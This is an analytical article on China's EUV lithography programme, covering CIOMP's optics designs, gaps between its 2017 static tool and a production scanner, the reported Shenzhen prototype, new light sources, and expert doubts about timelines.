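A scanner also needs stages that move the mask and wafer in sync. ASML specifies 96 fields per wafer for the NXE:3400B at 125 wafers an hour, which leaves 0.3 seconds per field. In that time the wafer must travel at least 33 mm, and the mask at least 132 mm because the optics reduce the image fourfold. If the two fall out of step by even a few nanometres during exposure, the image blurs. Tsinghua University, which was not a partner in CIOMP's project, had designed a magnetically levitated stage for fine movements by 2014. Wang's slides do not mention any test of the stage with EUV optics.

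Overlay requires the same control from one layer to the next. The machine has to find marks in the layers already on the wafer, correct for any stretching and place the new pattern on top. CIOMP reported a single pattern, so its 32 nm result provides no evidence about overlay. ASML's machines now align layers to within about a nanometre.

A scanner's mask is also harder to make. With a fivefold reduction, CIOMP's probable field covers 2.5 × 1.5 mm of the mask, and researchers can choose an area without serious defects. A scanner uses 104 × 132 mm, some 3,700 times the area, and repeats any serious defect in every field it prints. Some defects lie beneath the multilayer, where a small bump distorts the reflected wave even if the absorber pattern above is perfect.

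The Shanghai institute was simulating such defects and looking for ways to compensate for them, for example by shifting the pattern on the mask. Du and colleagues also discussed defect control for their 32 nm node mask. This was sensible preparatory work, but far short of supplying masks fit for production.

### Contamination and uptime

EUV light can leave carbon on mirrors when traces of organic vapour remain in the vacuum, and resist gives off such vapour during exposure. The Institute of Chemistry had built equipment to measure this outgassing. Debris from the plasma in tin sources can also coat nearby mirrors. Small losses multiply along the light path. If each of ten mirrors reflects 1% less light than before, the wafer receives almost 10% less. A research team can stop to clean or replace a mirror, but such stops reduce a factory's output.

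Production optics also have to stay aligned for months, which is hard even with two mirrors, as in the Berkeley tool. Once, letting gas into its vacuum chamber and pumping it out again appears to have changed the alignment. Another time, someone accidentally switched off the temperature control for 12 hours, and the wavefront changed as the chamber warmed by 1 °C. CIOMP has not published how long its objective held 0.75 nm or how many hours the apparatus could run.

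CIOMP was probably never asked to build any of these missing parts to production standard. The 02 Special Project classed EUV lithography as forward-looking research, and an expert panel passed a static tool, which it could hardly have done if the contract had called for a scanner. The lack of a scanner in 2017 therefore does not mean the project missed its targets, but it does show how much work remained. ASML had a complete scanner in 2006 and took another twelve years to reach the source power needed for volume production.

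## CIOMP's EUV work after 2017

In 2017, the year of the acceptance review, the Chinese state began developing EUV projection and illumination optics with numerical apertures of 0.33 and 0.55. Li Yanqiu of the Beijing Institute of Technology gives this date in the preface to a book on lithography optics. ASML's EUV machines use the same two apertures, so the goal was now optics that a chip factory could use. That year the state also began work on an immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machine for the 28–14 nm generation. The machine uses 193 nm light and has water between the last lens and the wafer, which allows a larger aperture.

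CIOMP was probably one of the institutes that received the EUV contracts, though the preface does not name them. A CIOMP design paper from 2021 acknowledges a major-project grant with a number beginning 2018ZX02, while the institute's 2015 design paper acknowledges one beginning 2008ZX02. "ZX02" very probably refers to the 02 Special Project, which would mean that the programme kept funding CIOMP's EUV optics after the acceptance review.

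### Designs for production optics

CIOMP had started designing optics for chip production before the project's acceptance review. The 2015 design comes from Wang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues describe two later ones in their 2023 review article. *Design of off-axis multi-reflective optical system based on particle swarm optimization* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents the remaining design. Jin Chunshui, who led the CIOMP team in the accepted project, co-wrote the 2015 and 2021 papers. All the figures in the table are calculated.

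| Year | Numerical aperture | Field at the wafer | Wavefront error (RMS) | Distortion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 26 × 2 mm | 0.36 nm | below 1.5 nm | Wang and colleagues |
| 2020 | 0.33 | 26 × 2 mm | below 0.19 nm | below 1 nm | Li and colleagues |
| 2021 | 0.33 | 26 × 2 mm | 0.15 nm | about 1 nm | Wu and colleagues |
| 2021 | 0.55 | 26 × 0.5 mm | below 0.42 nm | below 2 nm | Li and colleagues |

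(The 2023 review gives the 2015 design an aperture of 0.33, but the CIOMP paper lists 0.3. The review cites a doctoral thesis instead of the paper, so it may describe a different version.)

The calculated error fell by more than half between 2015 and 2021, even though the aperture grew slightly. Better starting layouts probably explain part of this. Optical design software improves a layout in small steps and usually ends close to where it began, so a poor first layout tends to give a poor result. Wu and colleagues described a six-mirror system with 16 parameters and wrote a function that scores each layout on the main optical errors and on practical requirements, such as keeping the mirrors from blocking each other's light. They then ran a particle swarm algorithm, in which a thousand candidate layouts move towards the best ones found so far. After each round, the algorithm replaced the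 worse half of the swarm with copies of the better half. The best layout became the starting point for ordinary optimisation.

An aperture of 0.55 makes it harder to keep the incoming and outgoing cones of light from overlapping at the mask, which is reflective, so light reaches and leaves it on the same side. Steeper light also casts longer shadows. Designers therefore reduce the image eightfold in the scanning direction but only fourfold across it. In the scanning direction, the aperture at the mask is then 0.55 / 8 ≈ 0.07, slightly smaller than the 0.08 of a machine with an aperture of 0.33 and a fourfold reduction. CIOMP's calculated error of 0.42 nm is less than half that of a 2022 design from the Beijing Institute of Technology with the same aperture and field. But the Beijing design has much less distortion (0.12 nm), and its designers also made sure it leaves room for the illumination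 optics.

Li and colleagues consider the designs from Beijing and Changchun comparable to those disclosed abroad, though they are partly judging their own work and acknowledge that companies keep their full designs secret. Their assessment is still plausible for designs with a numerical aperture of 0.33. A finished ASML objective has an error below 0.2 nm, so the error in its design must also be below 0.2 nm, and CIOMP's 2021 design reaches 0.15 nm.

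### Why a design is not a set of mirrors

The 2021 design's wavefront error of 0.15 nm assumes perfect mirrors, so it isn't an improvement on the 0.75 nm that CIOMP reported for real optics in 2017.

At the quality CIOMP reported in 2017, better designs would hardly help. If manufacturing and alignment added 0.7 nm of error, about what the two-mirror objective implies, the total would be 0.79 nm for the 2015 design and 0.72 nm for the 2021 design, combining the errors as a root of summed squares. For the 2021 design to reach ASML's 0.2 nm, manufacturing errors could add only 0.13 nm across all six mirrors. This is about 0.03 nm per surface, roughly a ninth of the error allowed per surface in the accepted objective.

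Designs with a lower calculated error can also have mirrors that are harder to make. The first version of the 2015 design had an error of 0.26 nm, but its third mirror departed from a sphere by 57 micrometres. A stronger asphere is harder to measure and requires polishers to remove more material, so Wang and colleagues reduced the departure to 45 micrometres, which raised the calculated error to 0.36 nm. Even in this version, light hits the fifth mirror over a range of angles wider than 15 degrees, which the designers expected to make the coating extremely difficult. The largest departure in the 2021 design is 60 micrometres.

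Simulations of assembly also predict much larger wavefront errors than the designs do. Cao and colleagues had predicted up to 1 nm for an assembled objective, and in 2022 their group lowered the predicted error to 0.6 nm, still three times ASML's limit. In another Beijing simulation, of a scanner running at 125 wafers an hour, one mirror warmed by almost 10 °C and the heating added 0.39 nm to the wavefront error. Compensating for the distortion could bring the total below 0.69 nm.

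CIOMP has not published a measured wavefront error for a six-mirror objective. Its papers are good evidence that it can design production optics, but they contain little evidence on whether it can manufacture them.

### The Shenzhen prototype

The next major news of CIOMP's work came in December 2025, when Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* cited anonymous sources describing a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project said that a team of former ASML engineers had completed it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when the article was published. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

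Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinates the companies and state institutes involved, according to Reuters. The builders salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others on second-hand markets. Two sources also said the builders used export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.

A single unnamed Reuters source credited CIOMP with a breakthrough in integrating EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational in early 2025. The optics still needed significant refinement. Two sources said the machine lagged behind ASML's mainly because researchers had struggled to obtain optics like those of Zeiss. CIOMP did not respond to Reuters.

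"Integrating" light into an optical system is vague. It could mean that CIOMP made the projection mirrors, built the illumination optics, or aligned mirrors made elsewhere. Reuters gives no aperture, wavefront error, field size or source power, and does not report that the machine had printed a pattern in photoresist. CIOMP's small static tool, a far simpler machine, had done so by 2017.

Earlier, in March 2025, Chinese media reported that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, a city next to Shenzhen, according to Asia Times. They credited CIOMP with the optics, Harbin Institute of Technology with the light source and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) with the integration. These reports may describe the same machine but give a different location, or they may be an unrelated rumour. They only weakly support CIOMP's involvement, since Reuters' source could have picked up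 the idea from the same rumours.

In *China's EUV "breakthrough"?* (2025), Paul van Gerven of Bits&Chips found little substance in the Reuters story. He argued that "prototype" was a generous name for the machine and that emitting EUV light is a long way from producing chips. His technical point is right, but a machine that combines a working source with scanner optics would still be a considerable step beyond anything China had announced.

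The Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, responded to the Reuters story two days later with a commentary. According to Asia Times, the commentary attacked Reuters' reliance on unnamed sources and what the newspaper considered Western unease about Chinese progress. It pointed to China's officially disclosed DUV machines and argued that export controls had encouraged domestic innovation. It did not deny that the laboratory exists, but this is very weak confirmation, because the newspaper's writers may have known nothing about a secret project and had political reasons not to deny a Chinese success.

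### Links to the accepted project

No public evidence connects the Shenzhen machine to the 2017 project's hardware. The accepted objective's field was almost certainly far too small for a scanner. The Shenzhen machine's builders could have used the static tool to test resists or coatings, but no source reports this.

The evidence about people is slightly better. CIOMP led the accepted project, and Jin Chunshui was still publishing designs for production optics in 2021. If the institute joined a national EUV project, it probably drew on his group, but Reuters does not name any CIOMP researcher. In March 2025 the institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates, along with research grants of up to 4 million yuan (about $560,000).

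Accounts of the wider EUV effort also include two of CIOMP's former partners, Harbin Institute of Technology (in the Dongguan reports) and the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. At the Shanghai institute, Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light-source technology, led a team that filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. Asia Times found no public sign of a formal connection between Lin and Huawei's EUV programme, and reported that he moved to Beihang University in October 2025.

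CIOMP's methods for measuring, coating and aligning aspheric mirrors would be useful in any EUV machine. They are the most plausible link to the accepted project, but that link is an inference. If the team copied ASML's machine as closely as the sources claim, it may also have copied the optical design and not needed CIOMP's.

### Export controls and AI chips

Chinese chipmakers cannot buy EUV scanners from ASML. The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block these sales in 2018, and in 2022 it introduced much broader controls on advanced chip technology. The restrictions also cover some DUV machines. ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China.

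The machine drew so much attention, even though it had made no chips, because manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung need EUV scanners to make the most advanced processors, including those that Nvidia and AMD design for artificial intelligence. The scanners print smaller circuits, which allow more computing power on a chip. A Chinese scanner that worked at production speed would weaken one of the main limits on China's supply of AI chips. Reuters' sources said the restrictions had already constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips.

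### A 15 W light source

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited a prototype EUV light source. Levi Li reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026) that the company claimed 90% domestic content and was three to five years from mass production. No source links the prototype to CIOMP or the Shenzhen machine.

The company's product page lists a source called the FlintNano LPP-OXXO, with a 1,000 W laser, more than 15 W of EUV output and over 100 hours of continuous operation. It is unclear whether this was the model on display, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). The output is one-fortieth of the 600 W in ASML's current machines, enough for perhaps seven or eight wafers an hour on ASML's 2018 model. A hundred hours is about four days, but a factory needs a source that runs for months.

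Langdao calls the product a low-power source. Such sources can be useful for inspecting masks or testing resists, so this one may have value even if it is unsuitable for a scanner.

Other Chinese groups have reported stronger results. According to Chinese media cited by Asia Times, Harbin's source produces around 100 W. It vaporises tin with a laser and passes an electric discharge through the vapour, a method that some analysts expect to be hard to scale. Lin's team reported converting 3.42% of laser energy into usable EUV light, and put the commercial standard at 5.5%. Langdao's conversion rate works out to about 1.5% from its listed figures, although the company may count only the light that reaches the end of its optics.

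### How seriously to take the progress

Two South Korean materials scientists interviewed by Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* suspected that China had reasons other than imminent production for publicizing its progress. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggested that China might be trying to persuade the United States and its allies to lift export restrictions. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results and attract more money. Ahn added that the South Korean company Esol could truthfully announce that it had developed an EUV source and printed a pattern, but that this would mean little for commercial chip production. Jo also reported that experts doubted China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years.

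These motives are plausible, but they are poor evidence about whether a machine works, because Chinese institutes would want to publicise a real advance as much as an exaggerated one. The builders of the Shenzhen prototype, however, hid it. Ahn's comparison with Esol is a useful warning about CIOMP's 2017 announcement too.

Ahn also noted that China had announced a 193 nm lithography machine years earlier and that he had yet to hear of its use in mass production. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS, supports his caution. It describes lithography as the most stubborn bottleneck in China's chip-equipment industry and notes persistent rumours of advances. SMEE, the leading Chinese supplier, had only 4% of the world market even for i-line machines, which use 365 nm light to make older types of chip.

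In July 2026, Levi Li reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China had begun producing home-grown immersion DUV machines. Ahn may still be right that no factory uses them at scale. But if these machines came out of the effort launched in 2017, moving from a state programme to limited production took about nine years. The EUV optics programme started the same year with a much harder task.

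The Shenzhen prototype is also worth taking seriously on technical grounds. ASML had to find out whether commercial EUV lithography was possible at all, while its imitators know that it is and can study ASML's parts. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that a Chinese EUV machine was undoubtedly feasible and that only the timeline was in question. He said meaningful progress would require a light source that is powerful and reliable and does not contaminate the machine too much.

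Much of the disagreement about dates comes from confusing the goal of making a few working chips with that of building a commercially viable machine. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its machines appeared in 2019. But researchers printed a layer of a working device on ASML's Alpha Demo Tool within about two years of the tool's delivery. If the Shenzhen machine produces a few working chips by 2030, the Korean experts could still be right that a commercially viable machine is more than a decade away.

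Optics are probably the largest obstacle to either goal. Stanciuc (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that even the leading Huawei-backed DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses. Its builders may have chosen them to save time, but the choice suggests that Chinese suppliers could not yet match them, even though DUV optics can tolerate wavefront errors about 14 times larger than EUV optics can.
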